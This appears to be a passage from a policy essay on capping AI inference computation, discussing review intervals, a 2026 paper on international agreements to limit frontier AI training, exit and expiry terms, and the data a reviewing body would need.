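The choice between a tax and a cap matters partly because a regulator can't correct a mistake until the next revision. If demand grows 2.1-fold a year, a cap that matches demand at one yearly review is too low by a factor of 2.1 at the next. If the regulator uses six-month-old data and changes take another six months to come into force, the factor is 4.4.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how such an agreement should loosen or end. It assumes that NATO members and China have signed an agreement capping training computation. It surveys treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and finds that they mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave, and that none specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty.

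Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by how accurately they track the risk, how easily others can verify them, how much freedom they leave to member states, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI is a more accurate guide, but countries may disagree about whether it has happened. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit could sabotage a condition based on the absence of AI incidents by causing one.

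The recommendation combines several of these. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a country could leave with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data center so far, about four months, so that members could respond if an outsider started building one.

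Five years is too long to leave an inference cap unchanged. In the middle case, demand would grow about 41-fold in that time, and the AI work possible per FLOP would grow about 240-fold. A five-year treaty could still have its members review the cap every year and use a formula to adjust it between reviews. Four months' notice may also be too long for inference, because an outsider that already had training chips could switch them to inference within days.

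An end date is also a problem because, as Finke notes, developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing. Under an inference cap, companies could stockpile chips, or use them for training, and switch them all to inference on the day the cap ended. Raising the cap in steps would avoid that jump. The law should also specify what happens if reviewers can't agree. If the old level stays in force, opponents of a change can block it by delaying, and if the cap lapses, opponents of the cap can end it the same way.

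A reviewing body would need better data than anyone has now:

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| Operations run for inference, including developers' own use and trial answers in training | Measuring present use and checking compliance |
| Permit prices and the cost of running a FLOP | Measuring how tightly the cap binds |
| Queues, usage quotas and unused permits | Finding unmet demand or a surplus |
| FLOP needed to finish a fixed set of real jobs, repeated every quarter | Measuring algorithmic progress without relying on prices |
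| Purchases by customers who receive randomly chosen prices for a year | Estimating elasticity |
| Locations of chips, and sales to countries outside the cap | Detecting leakage |
| Results of capability tests, and reports of serious incidents | Judging whether the permitted amount of AI is dangerous |

The fixed set of jobs would be the hardest to keep useful. Reviewers would have to keep the jobs secret so that developers couldn't train for them, and replace some each year as people's work with AI changed. They would also need access to closed models' FLOP counts.
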